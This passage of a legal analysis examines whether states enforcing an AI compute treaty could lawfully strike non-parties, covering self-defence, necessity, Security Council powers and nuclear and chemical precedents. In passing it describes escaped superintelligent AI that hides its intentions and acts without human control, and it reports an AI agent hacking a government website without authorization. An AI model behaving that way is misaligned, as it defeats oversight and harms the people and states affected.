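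Buchan uses causation to limit this kind of responsibility. The state is responsible only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Harm from an escaped model would usually pass this test, but the test works badly when any one of several causes would have been enough, as might happen if two rival systems escaped at about the same time. The link between the conduct and the harm must also be close enough to justify holding the state responsible. Courts have variously asked whether the harm was direct, proximate or reasonably foreseeable.

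If harm must be direct, the holdout might escape responsibility, because the model would have made many decisions of its own between the training run and the damage. A foreseeability test is more promising for treaty members. Under that test, responsibility depends on what a reasonable state in the same position would have expected in the ordinary course of events. A government that ignored detailed warnings from other states could not easily claim that the harm was unexpected, though it could still point out that experts disagreed about the danger.

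Even if Buchan is right, his theory does not help members justify striking before any harm occurs. He thinks a state uses force only when its conduct produces harmful effects. In his view, a state does not use force by sending troops into another country without harming anyone, or by planting software capable of an attack in its networks, though either might be an unlawful threat. A training run inside the holdout's own territory is much further from a use of force than either. His argument would help a victim hold the state responsible after an escaped AI had caused damage, but that would be too late if the AI killed everybody.

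It is also unclear who the attacker would be. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes superintelligent systems as agents that would pursue their own objectives without human control. This is meant as a reason to ban them, but it makes self-defence against a non-party harder to justify, because an attack by an AI acting for itself does not come from the state in the usual sense. A private company may also have trained the AI, and a company's conduct is generally not attributed to the state unless the state directs or controls it.

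Some governments, including the United States government, claim a right to attack armed groups inside a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. That doctrine might apply to a private laboratory whose AI was attacking other countries, if other states accepted the doctrine and treated the AI or its developer as an armed group. The doctrine is disputed. It also requires an actual or imminent armed attack, and a company that is only training a model has not launched an attack.

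AI has already caused accidental harm across borders. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), by Tsvetelina van Benthem, cites reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorization. She asks what would follow if an AI that a state used for its own defence interfered with another country without its operators' knowledge. She treats this as a possible violation of sovereignty, which has a much lower threshold than an armed attack and would not justify airstrikes.

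Nobody can say when the feared attack would come, either. A training run has an expected finishing date, but experts don't know which run, if any, will produce a superintelligence, or how soon it would act against people. MIRI's draft therefore requires only that the forbidden research be imminent, not the attack. A state preparing to switch on its chips could meet this condition years before anyone built a dangerous system.

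The legal case for a strike would be stronger if a holdout's AI had already escaped and was causing deaths on a large scale in other countries. Those countries could then point to something much closer to an armed attack, and might lawfully destroy the computers running the AI if that would stop the harm. Lawyers would still argue about whether the holdout was responsible. But this right would arise only once the disaster was under way, and MIRI wants to prevent the system from existing.

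### Necessity, proportionality and reporting

A defender may use force only if peaceful measures would not be enough. In *Nicaragua*, the Court found the American actions unnecessary partly because they came months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. In *Oil Platforms*, it called necessity a strict and objective requirement that leaves no room for discretion. A treaty member's sincere belief that it had to strike would therefore not by itself make the strike lawful.

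To justify a strike, members would have to show, for example, why they could not deny the non-party more chips, offer it outside help with safety testing, or wait for further evidence. A very large training run could take a non-party a year, which would leave time to try at least some of these alternatives. The force must also be able to avert the danger. If the non-party has already copied a partly trained model to another site, bombing the first data center might achieve little.

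Necessity is a further problem for MIRI's side. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that states would have much less reason to defy a ban if most of the world understood that superintelligence meant suicide. That seems right, but it suggests that overwhelming evidence would make most strikes unnecessary. A coalition would be most likely to need force when a capable government found the evidence unconvincing, and a court might then find it unconvincing too. The coalition could still face a reckless government that ignored clear evidence, and its plea of self-defence would be strongest in that case.

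The proportionality requirement limits force to what is needed to stop the attack. Treaty members could meet it fairly easily if everyone accepted their estimate of the danger, since destroying one data center is a small harm compared with extinction. But almost any harm is small by that comparison. A 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so a government that used expected deaths to judge proportionality could justify an enormous war on weak evidence. It would also have to count the people who might die if the holdout retaliated, especially with nuclear weapons.

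MIRI's draft weakens this requirement further. Its test is whether the force is proportionate to preventing prohibited activities, which need not amount to an attack. Even the smallest strike that would stop a training run could be excessive if the run posed little danger.

The reporting requirement is the easiest to fix. MIRI's draft requires a public statement but no report to the Security Council. In *Nicaragua*, the Court said that failing to report can be evidence that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. The drafters could add a duty to report immediately. They would also need to say that the right of self-defence ends once the Council has taken the necessary measures, which is missing from their list of reasons to stop an action. Both duties would cause difficulty for a state that wanted to keep its cyber sabotage secret.

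### The case for stretching the rule

Supporters of early strikes can argue that the old tests assume a defender can see an attack coming in time to stop it. Webster was thinking of ships and soldiers. If MIRI is right, a superintelligence might hide its intentions until nobody could resist it, so the attack would never be both imminent and preventable. A rule that made states wait for imminence would deny them self-defence when they needed it most. Their last chance to act might come before the AI existed, while they could still destroy the chips.

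Two of Bethlehem's factors support this argument: the possible harm is extreme, and there might be no later opportunity to prevent it. But the factors also include how likely and how imminent an attack is, and treaty members have little firm evidence on either. The argument also sets no clear limit on how early a state could act, because a government that feared missing its last chance would always have a reason to move sooner. Destroying a data center before it opens is safer than destroying it during a training run, and stopping the delivery of chips is safer still.

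The International Court of Justice came closest to recognizing a special rule for threats to survival in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It concluded that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say definitively whether that held in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on these conclusions, which passed on the president's casting vote. Advocates of early strikes can argue that if survival might excuse even the use of a nuclear weapon, it should excuse a conventional attack on a data centre.

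However, the UN General Assembly had asked the Court about a type of weapon, and the passage concerns what a state may use when it is already defending itself. It does not say that a state whose survival is in danger may strike before an attack. In the same opinion, the Court held that necessity and proportionality apply whatever weapon a state uses. A nuclear-armed holdout facing a large bombing campaign might also cite the passage in its favor. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the Court said more directly that Article 51 does not allow force "to protect perceived security interests" beyond its strict limits.

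Craig Martin, an American law professor, examined a similar proposal for climate change in his 2020 article "Atmospheric Intervention?" He expects that as climate damage grows, governments may want to loosen the rules on using force so that they can threaten or attack "climate rogue states" that refuse to cut emissions. They could build on earlier attempts to widen the exceptions to those rules, such as for humanitarian intervention and the fight against terrorism. Martin warns against this because looser rules would make war more likely and could badly damage the legal order that restrains it.

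The evidence for dangerous climate change is much stronger than the evidence that a particular training run will end in disaster. If settled science and millions of likely victims do not entitle an island state to bomb a foreign coal plant, a contested forecast about AI seems a poor basis for bombing a data center. Treaty members could more easily show that force would be effective, because destroying one data center might stop the most dangerous project in the world, whereas destroying one coal plant would barely affect the climate. But self-defence would still require an armed attack by the non-party.

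Governments with other motives could also use a looser rule. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports on a paper by Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official. He considers what the United States might do if China were about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning. Stokes lists missile and bomb attacks as the final and most dangerous option, after sabotage and cyberattacks. His concern is largely that China might build AGI first. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers in self-defence. If fear of a rival's AI were enough grounds for an attack, it probably would be. A UN panel on security threats made the same point about preventive war in 2004: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

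### Pleading necessity instead

A coalition that could not prove self-defence might plead necessity, admitting that its strike broke the law but arguing that it had no choice. This plea is separate from the requirement that defensive force be necessary. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected state or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the rule it broke excludes that plea.

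Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* is a weak precedent for striking a non-party to prevent a disaster. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker ran aground off Cornwall and began leaking oil. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The International Law Commission mentions this as an example of necessity and notes that no state protested. But the ship was abandoned, lay outside any other state's territory, and was already causing damage.

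The plea of necessity can also cover more distant dangers than Webster's test does. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's decision to abandon a dam project on the Danube because it feared environmental damage. The court said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, which might help treaty members if they could prove that a training run would end in catastrophe. But Hungary lost, partly because the dangers it described were uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them. Treaty members would probably face the same objections.

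Some members might also have helped to create the danger. American and Chinese companies developed the leading models, published much of the research and sold many of the chips. The Court held it against Hungary that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation it complained of. The United States or China could face a similar objection if it bombed a smaller country for developing AI that its own companies had developed first.

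Article 26 is an even larger obstacle, because it rules out excusing a breach of a peremptory norm. The ban on aggression is such a norm, so necessity could not excuse an airstrike large enough to amount to aggression. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 26 also covers lesser uses of force, so necessity might still excuse a minor act of sabotage. Belgium argued necessity before the Court in 1999 to defend NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the Court never ruled on the argument. Even if a coalition's necessity defence succeeded, Article 27 leaves open whether it would have to compensate the holdout for its data center.

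## Could the UN Security Council impose the limits on non-parties?

The UN Security Council could order a state that never joined a compute treaty to obey the treaty's limits, and it could authorize other states to use force if that state refused. Almost every possible holdout is one of the UN's 193 members, which agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The third-party rule, which protects states from treaties they have not joined, would not exempt such a member, because its duty to obey the Council comes from the Charter.

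That consent was very general. Brazil ratified the Charter in 1945, when it could not have considered limits on AI training. But states often accept an institution without knowing what it will decide, and under Article 24 the Council acts on behalf of all members. A state would also find it hard to escape by leaving the UN. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, and Indonesia, the only member to have announced its departure, returned within two years.

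### How the Council can bind a state

Before the Council can take any enforcement measure, it must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, according to the United Nations' guide to Council practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*.

A threat to the peace is much easier to establish than the armed attack that self-defence requires, because there need not be an attacker or hostile intent. In 2014, for example, the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. By the same reasoning, it could declare an AI project a threat even if the project's own government believes it is safe.

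The Council can then order measures short of force under Article 41, which gives cutting trade, communications and diplomatic relations as examples. In 1995 Duško Tadić, who was on trial for war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal trying him because the Charter doesn't mention criminal courts. The tribunal's appeal judges held that Article 41 allowed the Council to create it, though they added that the Council is not above the law. A limit on AI training could rest on the same article. A state outside the treaty could not object that its data centers are a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of domestic affairs, makes an exception for enforcement measures.

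Article 42 allows military action if the Council considers that peaceful measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so the Council doesn't have to try sanctions first. The Charter's drafters expected members to put troops at the Council's disposal under Article 43, but no state has ever signed the necessary agreement, so the Council authorizes willing states to act instead. Force authorized by the Council is neither aggression nor a breach of the prohibition of force, so it avoids the conflict with a peremptory norm that could void a treaty clause allowing strikes. Article 2(5) also forbids UN members to help the target state.

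Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other treaty. Libya tested this in 1992, after the Council ordered it to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that a convention on attacks against aircraft entitled it to try them itself. The International Court of Justice refused to intervene, holding that the duty to obey the Council seemed to prevail over the convention (*The Security Council as World Legislature*, Talmon 2005, quotes the passage). A Council order on compute could therefore override a holdout's defence pact with a treaty member, or its right under trade law to buy chips, while the compute treaty itself could not.

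Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the organization to ensure that the few states outside the UN act in accordance with the Charter's principles, as far as is necessary to maintain international peace and security. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought this created duties for non-members, but the International Court of Justice said in 1971 that Articles 24 and 25 do not bind them. The Council can still order UN members to stop trading with a non-member. Taiwan, with its chip industry, is the hardest case, because it has no UN seat and China would presumably veto any text that treated it as a state.

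### Laws for every state

For most of its history the Council gave orders about particular conflicts. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, dates the change to general rules to Resolution 1373, which the Council passed 17 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The resolution required every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets, without naming any country or group. Talmon points out that several of its provisions were almost identical to those of a convention on terrorist financing that was not yet in force. A compute coalition would similarly want the Council to copy limits from a treaty that many states had not ratified and impose them on every state.

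Resolution 1373 met little resistance. Thirty-seven states spoke in a Council debate on it in January 2002, and according to Talmon none complained that the Council was legislating.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is a closer precedent because it concerns dangerous technology and covers states outside the weapons treaties. The Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace. It decided that all states must refuse any support to non-state actors seeking such weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against those actors. States must also account for and guard sensitive materials, police their borders, and control exports. They had six months to report to a new committee.

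India, Israel and Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT, owed these duties like every other state. But the resolution did not extend the NPT to them. Its fifth paragraph left the rights and duties of the treaties' parties unchanged, and the United States assured other governments that no state would have to adopt a treaty it had not joined. Pakistan and India kept their nuclear weapons, because the duties concerned terrorists and smugglers rather than state arsenals.

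Even so, several governments objected. Ambassador Nambiar wrote in India's *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that the Charter did not give the Council treaty-making powers, and that India could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified. Iran's representative made a similar complaint in the *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*, adding that the states subject to the rules had no part in making them.

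Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously. But the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) shows that Pakistan thought it had conceded little. Its ambassador said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and that a body of 15 states was not representative. He also ruled out any inspection of Pakistan's nuclear sites. The ambassador of Spain, which had co-sponsored the text, said that the Council was legislating for the whole international community, and welcomed the consensus for that reason.

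Compliance has been broad but uneven. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, found early on that states were cooperating with the committee and asking for advice, though some were suspicious about how the Council would enforce the rules. By 2016, 176 of the 193 UN members had sent at least one report, but North Korea had not. A report shows only that a government has answered the committee, not that its border guards can find a smuggled centrifuge. The committee was meant to last at most two years, but its mandate now runs until November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

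Talmon concluded that the Council may make general laws only to deal with a real threat to the peace, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. He did not think such laws could replace ordinary treaty-making. Eric Rosand, an American lawyer writing in 2004, also thought the Council had acted within its powers. He saw legislation as a useful answer to urgent threats that a treaty would take years to address, but wanted the Council to use it sparingly and consult other states more widely.

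A compute limit would be hard to reconcile with both men's conditions. Almost no government wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons, so Resolution 1540 required states to do more of what most already favored. A cap on AI training would require some states to give up a technology they badly want because of a danger they may not believe in. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, is more skeptical about the Council's role in general. She accepts that the earlier resolutions bind states, but denies that the Council is a legislature and thinks world politics now makes it impossible to expand this role.

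### What a compute resolution would have to say

A compute resolution copied from Resolution 1540 would miss most of the danger. Resolution 1540 targets non-state actors, which it defines as those "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That definition excludes government laboratories and probably companies training models under a government license. To cover them, a compute resolution would have to restrict states themselves.

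A resolution could begin by finding that unsupervised work toward superintelligence, whoever does it, threatens international peace and security, and state that the Council is acting under Chapter VII, the UN Charter's chapter on enforcement. The main clause might then read: "Decides that all States shall refrain from, and shall prevent in their territory, any unauthorized AI training run above 10^24 FLOP." The verb "decides" is important. Pakistan stressed in 2004 that only the paragraphs beginning with "decides" created binding duties, whereas "calls upon" usually only urges states to act.

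The resolution would also have to specify who can authorize training runs and change the limit. If it gave those powers to the treaty's technical body, non-parties would have to obey an agency in which they had no vote. The Council could keep the powers itself, but then any permanent member could veto a change. That would make it hard to lower the limit as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute.

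Another clause would have to require states to admit inspectors, since a duty to file reports would not oblige them to open their data centers. The Council could also forbid all states, including those that never joined the treaty, to sell chips to a violator.

The resolution should expire unless the Council renews it. Otherwise, ending it would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. If the danger turned out to be exaggerated, the United States or China could keep its competitors under the limit after everyone else wanted to lift it.

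None of these clauses would authorize an airstrike. At the vote on Resolution 1540, the Philippines noted assurances that the text did not authorize enforcement against states that failed to comply, and Germany said any such measures would need further Council decisions. But Wang cites commentators who feared that governments might claim an "implied authorization" to intervene. A compute resolution could prevent this by stating that it permits no force without a further Council decision.

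If the Council wanted to permit a strike, it would normally authorize states to use "all necessary measures" for a stated purpose. A careful resolution would name the facility, limit the purpose to disabling it, exclude attacks on the government and the wider power grid, set an expiry date, and require reports. It would also specify who decides whether the state has broken the limit. The Council could decide this case by case, after hearing the accused government. Or it could authorize strikes in advance whenever an inspectorate reports a violation, which would be faster, but the permanent members would be approving a bombing without knowing which state would be bombed.

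A state outside the treaty would at least get a hearing before the Security Council. When the Council discusses a dispute, Article 32 of the UN Charter requires it to invite any state that is a party to the dispute to join the discussion, though not to vote. MIRI's draft treaty gives states outside it no such right.

### Would the Council agree?

The Council has discussed AI several times without coming close to a resolution imposing compute limits. At its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", while Russia doubted that the Council was the right place for the discussion. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired another meeting in 2024.

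On September 23, 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Council members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone, Arab News reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Such statements could support a finding under Article 39, but only the Council can make one.

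The speakers disagreed on what should follow. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and a system for reporting serious incidents. Britain, France and China favored stronger rules in general terms. White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

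The United States can block a resolution on its own. Under Article 27, a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and fails if China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States votes against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement measures, so a permanent member could veto sanctions on itself.

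Britain's ambassador said in 2004 that Resolution 1540 bound permanent members as much as anyone else. At the same meeting, Pakistan's ambassador said that the Council could not enforce the obligations of its five nuclear-armed permanent members because they hold vetoes. Both were right, and both points apply to a compute limit. It could legally bind the United States and China, which have most of the world's advanced AI projects, but the Council could never order a strike on either country without that country's agreement.

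Permanent members can also use the veto to protect other states. If Japan refused to join, the Council could threaten it with force only if the United States declined to veto action against a close ally. Russia could block a strike on a data center in Belarus. The Council would be most likely to authorize force against a state that no permanent member would protect, and chip controls could probably keep most such states within the limits without an airstrike.

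Rivalry can easily block even a modest Security Council resolution, as a 2024 dispute over weapons in space showed. In April, the United States and Japan proposed a resolution urging states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already barred its parties, including Russia, from placing such weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for the resolution and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. A rival Russian text in May, covering all weapons in space, received only seven votes.

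These obstacles would be much smaller if all five permanent members had already joined the compute treaty. They could then expect other governments to accept the same limits. But the limits might look like rules imposed by a small group. Africa and Latin America have no permanent seat, and most of the states that had to obey the resolution would have had no vote on it. IILJ, an international law institute at New York University, notes that there is no formal process for reviewing the Council's decisions, so the ultimate checks are political, including refusal to comply. A non-party that thought the limits unjust could not appeal against them and might ignore them.

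### Authorized force can go further than intended

On March 17, 2011, the Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's forces were closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi. Ten members voted in favor, while Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. The text ruled out a foreign occupation force and did not mention removing Gaddafi.

NATO aircraft stopped the advance, but the bombing continued for seven months, until rebels had taken the country and killed Gaddafi. American, British and French leaders argued that civilians could not be safe while he held power. Russia and China accused NATO of going beyond its mandate, and Russia cited Libya when it vetoed a resolution on Syria that October. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change.

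Members of a compute coalition could follow the same reasoning. After destroying a data center, they might argue that the danger remains as long as the government intends to rebuild it, and then bomb power stations or try to overthrow the government. Once the Council has authorized open-ended force, a permanent member taking part can veto any attempt to end the authorization. A fixed expiry date would reduce this problem, because the attackers would have to win another vote to continue. Precise limits might also help persuade Russia and China not to block the authorization.

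Delay is a smaller problem if governments plan ahead. The Council passed Resolution 1373 in under three weeks, but Resolution 1540 took seven months from George W. Bush's request, including about six months of private talks among its sponsors. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Council took more than three months to endorse the Secretary-General's call for a global ceasefire, largely because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning the World Health Organization. During delays this long, a state that already had enough chips could finish a training run above the treaty's limit. If the Council had already adopted the limit and inspection rules, it would only have to decide how to respond to a particular breach.

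### The General Assembly as a fallback

When a veto blocks the Council, governments can turn to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote. In November 1950, after the Soviet Union had begun vetoing action on the Korean War, the Assembly adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace. It allows the Assembly to take up a threat to the peace at once and recommend collective measures if disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting. Nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session, and no state can veto the request.

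In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council action on their attack on Egypt, the Assembly used the procedure to call for a ceasefire and create a peacekeeping force, which entered with Egypt's consent. The Assembly used it again in March 2022 after a Russian veto, and 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

The General Assembly could recommend, by a two-thirds majority, that all states stop selling AI chips to a holdout. The vote would show that support for the policy went far beyond a few chip-producing countries. But under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the Assembly can generally only recommend such measures. The holdout would have no duty to stop its training run, and other states could keep selling it chips. Unlike a binding Security Council decision, a recommendation would probably not override trade agreements or defence pacts.

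A General Assembly recommendation would not make an unlawful airstrike lawful. Article 11 of the UN Charter requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs action to the Council, and in 1962 the International Court of Justice read "action" to mean enforcement, which only the Council can order. The Uniting for Peace resolution, which some lawyers cite as authority for the Assembly to recommend force, provides for armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A training run that has not yet harmed anyone would be at most a threat to the peace, so the resolution would not allow the Assembly to recommend bombing it.

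## Has force ever been used to impose a treaty's rules on states outside it?

No government seems to have attacked another state to enforce a nonproliferation treaty that the target had never joined. The preamble to MIRI's draft treaty cites nonproliferation agreements as a precedent, but they offer little direct support for striking a state that never joined. Britain used force in the nineteenth century against states that refused its terms for ending the slave trade, though most of them had already promised by treaty to end it.

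### The nuclear cases by treaty status

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accepts the nuclear weapons of five states that had tested a bomb before 1967, and its other members promise not to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. They built nuclear weapons, and no one bombed them to prevent it. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all members when other states bombed them over their nuclear programs.

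| Target | Status under the NPT | What others did | Legal ground claimed | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1974 and 1998 | Never joined | Limits on nuclear trade, later national sanctions | A state's freedom to choose what it sells and whom it aids | Security Council condemned the 1998 tests; most US sanctions ended by late 2001 |
| Pakistan, 1998 | Never joined | National sanctions | Same | Same |
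| Israel, since the 1960s | Never joined | Calls to join and to accept inspections | None needed | Israel refused |
| North Korea, since 2003 | Announced its withdrawal; others dispute its validity | UN sanctions from 2006 | Security Council decisions under Chapter VII | Council unanimous until 2017; China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Party | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Self-defence | Council unanimously condemned Israel |
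| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Party | Inspections, sanctions, bombing and the 2003 invasion | The Council's 1990 authorization of force and its 1991 ceasefire terms | France, Russia and China disputed the authority to invade |
| Syria, 2007 | Party | Israel bombed a suspected reactor | None at the time | Council took no action |
| Iran, June 2025 | Party | Israel, then the United States, bombed nuclear sites | Self-defence, including defence of an ally | No Council resolution on the strikes |
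| Iran, from February 2026 | Party | The United States and Israel began a wider war | Same | Council condemned Iran's attacks on Gulf states but not the strikes on Iran |

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Security Council condemned the tests in Resolution 1172, called on both countries to stop developing the weapons, and urged them to join the NPT. It did not impose sanctions or threaten force. The United States cut aid and military sales under its own laws, but lifted most of these sanctions after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear goods exempted India from their ban on selling to states that had not put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. This allowed India to buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its nuclear weapons and staying outside the treaty.

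Governments did consider attacking outsiders. In 1963, before the NPT existed, the American envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear program. Khrushchev showed no interest, and in September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. Indian officials reportedly considered bombing Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in the early 1980s. In 1988 India and Pakistan instead agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of sites each January.

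North Korea is the best example of an international body imposing the NPT's rules on a state that says it has left. Resolution 1718, which the Security Council adopted after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, ordered the country to abandon its nuclear weapons and meet the obligations of NPT members. The Council imposed sanctions and said any additional measures would need a further decision. North Korea has tested five more bombs since then. American officials had planned a strike on its Yongbyon reactor in 1994, when it was still an NPT member.

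### What the attackers claimed

None of the attackers in the table claimed that the NPT gave it a right to use force. Israel, which bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, has never joined the treaty and could hardly have claimed to be enforcing it.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* called Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It noted that Iraq had been a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and had accepted inspections, while Israel was not a party. All 15 Council members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, according to the Council's voting record. In 2025 Iran asked the UN to apply it to the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, The New Region reported.

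Israel's foreign minister gave its reasons for the June 2025 attack on Iran in a letter to the Security Council, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025). The letter mentions that the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, had found Iran in breach of its NPT inspection obligations, but it uses the breach as evidence of a threat. Israel said it was acting in self-defence against an imminent danger, at the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Just Security, an American law and policy site, replied that the attack was plainly unlawful because Iran was not carrying out an armed attack on Israel when Israel struck.

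The United States gave a similar explanation. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* reported strikes on three nuclear sites as collective self-defence of Israel. After the much larger attack of February 28, 2026, the mission's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* cited past attacks by Iran and its allies, threats to American forces and shipping, and the defence of Israel, and described the war as the latest stage of an existing conflict. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* rejected this account.

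Other governments were more divided than they had been in 1981. At an emergency Security Council meeting on the first day of the 2026 war, many countries urged the United States and Israel to stop (Lederer and Amiri, *Israel, U.S. stiff-arm U.N. during emergency Security Council meeting*, 2026), but most of the Council's 15 members did not explicitly condemn them (PassBlue, *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran*, 2026). The Arab League's observer complained that Israel claimed to be preventing proliferation while refusing to join the NPT or accept inspections (Iran Watch, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, 2026). The Council soon condemned Iran's "egregious" attacks on its Gulf neighbours (United Nations, *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*, 2026).

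States may therefore have become more tolerant of attacks on suspected weapons programs. That tolerance could help a future compute coalition politically, but it is weak evidence of a new legal right, since a government may stay silent to avoid a quarrel with the United States.

Staying out of the NPT alone probably did not protect India, Pakistan and Israel. They built bombs before anyone acted against them, and the United States was friendly with Israel and needed Pakistan at key moments. Iraq, Syria and Iran had hostile relations with Israel, no finished bomb and no ally willing to fight for them. But some Iranian politicians now see membership as a bad deal. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that a hardline party called for withdrawal in October 2026, arguing that recent wars proved Iran needed nuclear weapons for deterrence. La Nouvelle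 Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reported that on November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, asked the government to study withdrawal. Later that month the foreign ministry said it had received no such decision and that Iran remained a party, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

### Chemical weapons: three closer cases

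The closest examples of force being used to impose a treaty's rules on a non-party involve chemical weapons. Iraq did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2009, yet the United States and Britain bombed it in 1998 and invaded it in 2003, partly over suspected chemical weapons.

The rules that the United States and its allies claimed to enforce by invading Iraq in 2003 came from the Security Council. After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and Iraq accepted the terms in writing. As Just Security points out, the United States justified the 2003 invasion by Iraq's breach of that ceasefire resolution, not by preventive self-defence. Many governments denied that an old authorization could justify a new war, and the invaders found no stockpiles. A compute coalition could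 use this precedent only against a state that had already accepted limits on AI from the Council, for example after losing a war.

Sudan had made no such promise to the Council. On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory near Khartoum. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa two weeks earlier, and US officials said a soil sample from the site contained an ingredient of VX nerve gas. Sudan did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until the following year. But the United States reported the strike to the Council as self-defence against terrorism and did not claim to be enforcing the convention.

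Of these cases, al-Shifa may be the most like the strike MIRI's draft would allow. The United States relied on its own secret intelligence to destroy a factory in Sudan, with no inspection first. Outside experts soon questioned the soil sample, and the factory had been making medicines for a poor country. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but none went. The factory's owner sued for compensation, but American courts refused to judge the decision to strike.

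The third case, Syria in 2013, involved a threat of force that was never carried out. On August 21, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to the American figure of 1,429. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, and President Barack Obama prepared to attack.

Syria was not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. But in 1968 it had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans using chemical weapons in war but does not ban possessing them. Lawyers could argue over whether the Protocol applied to a civil war, but customary law prohibited using the weapons there too. Syria therefore broke a rule that already bound it when it used them.

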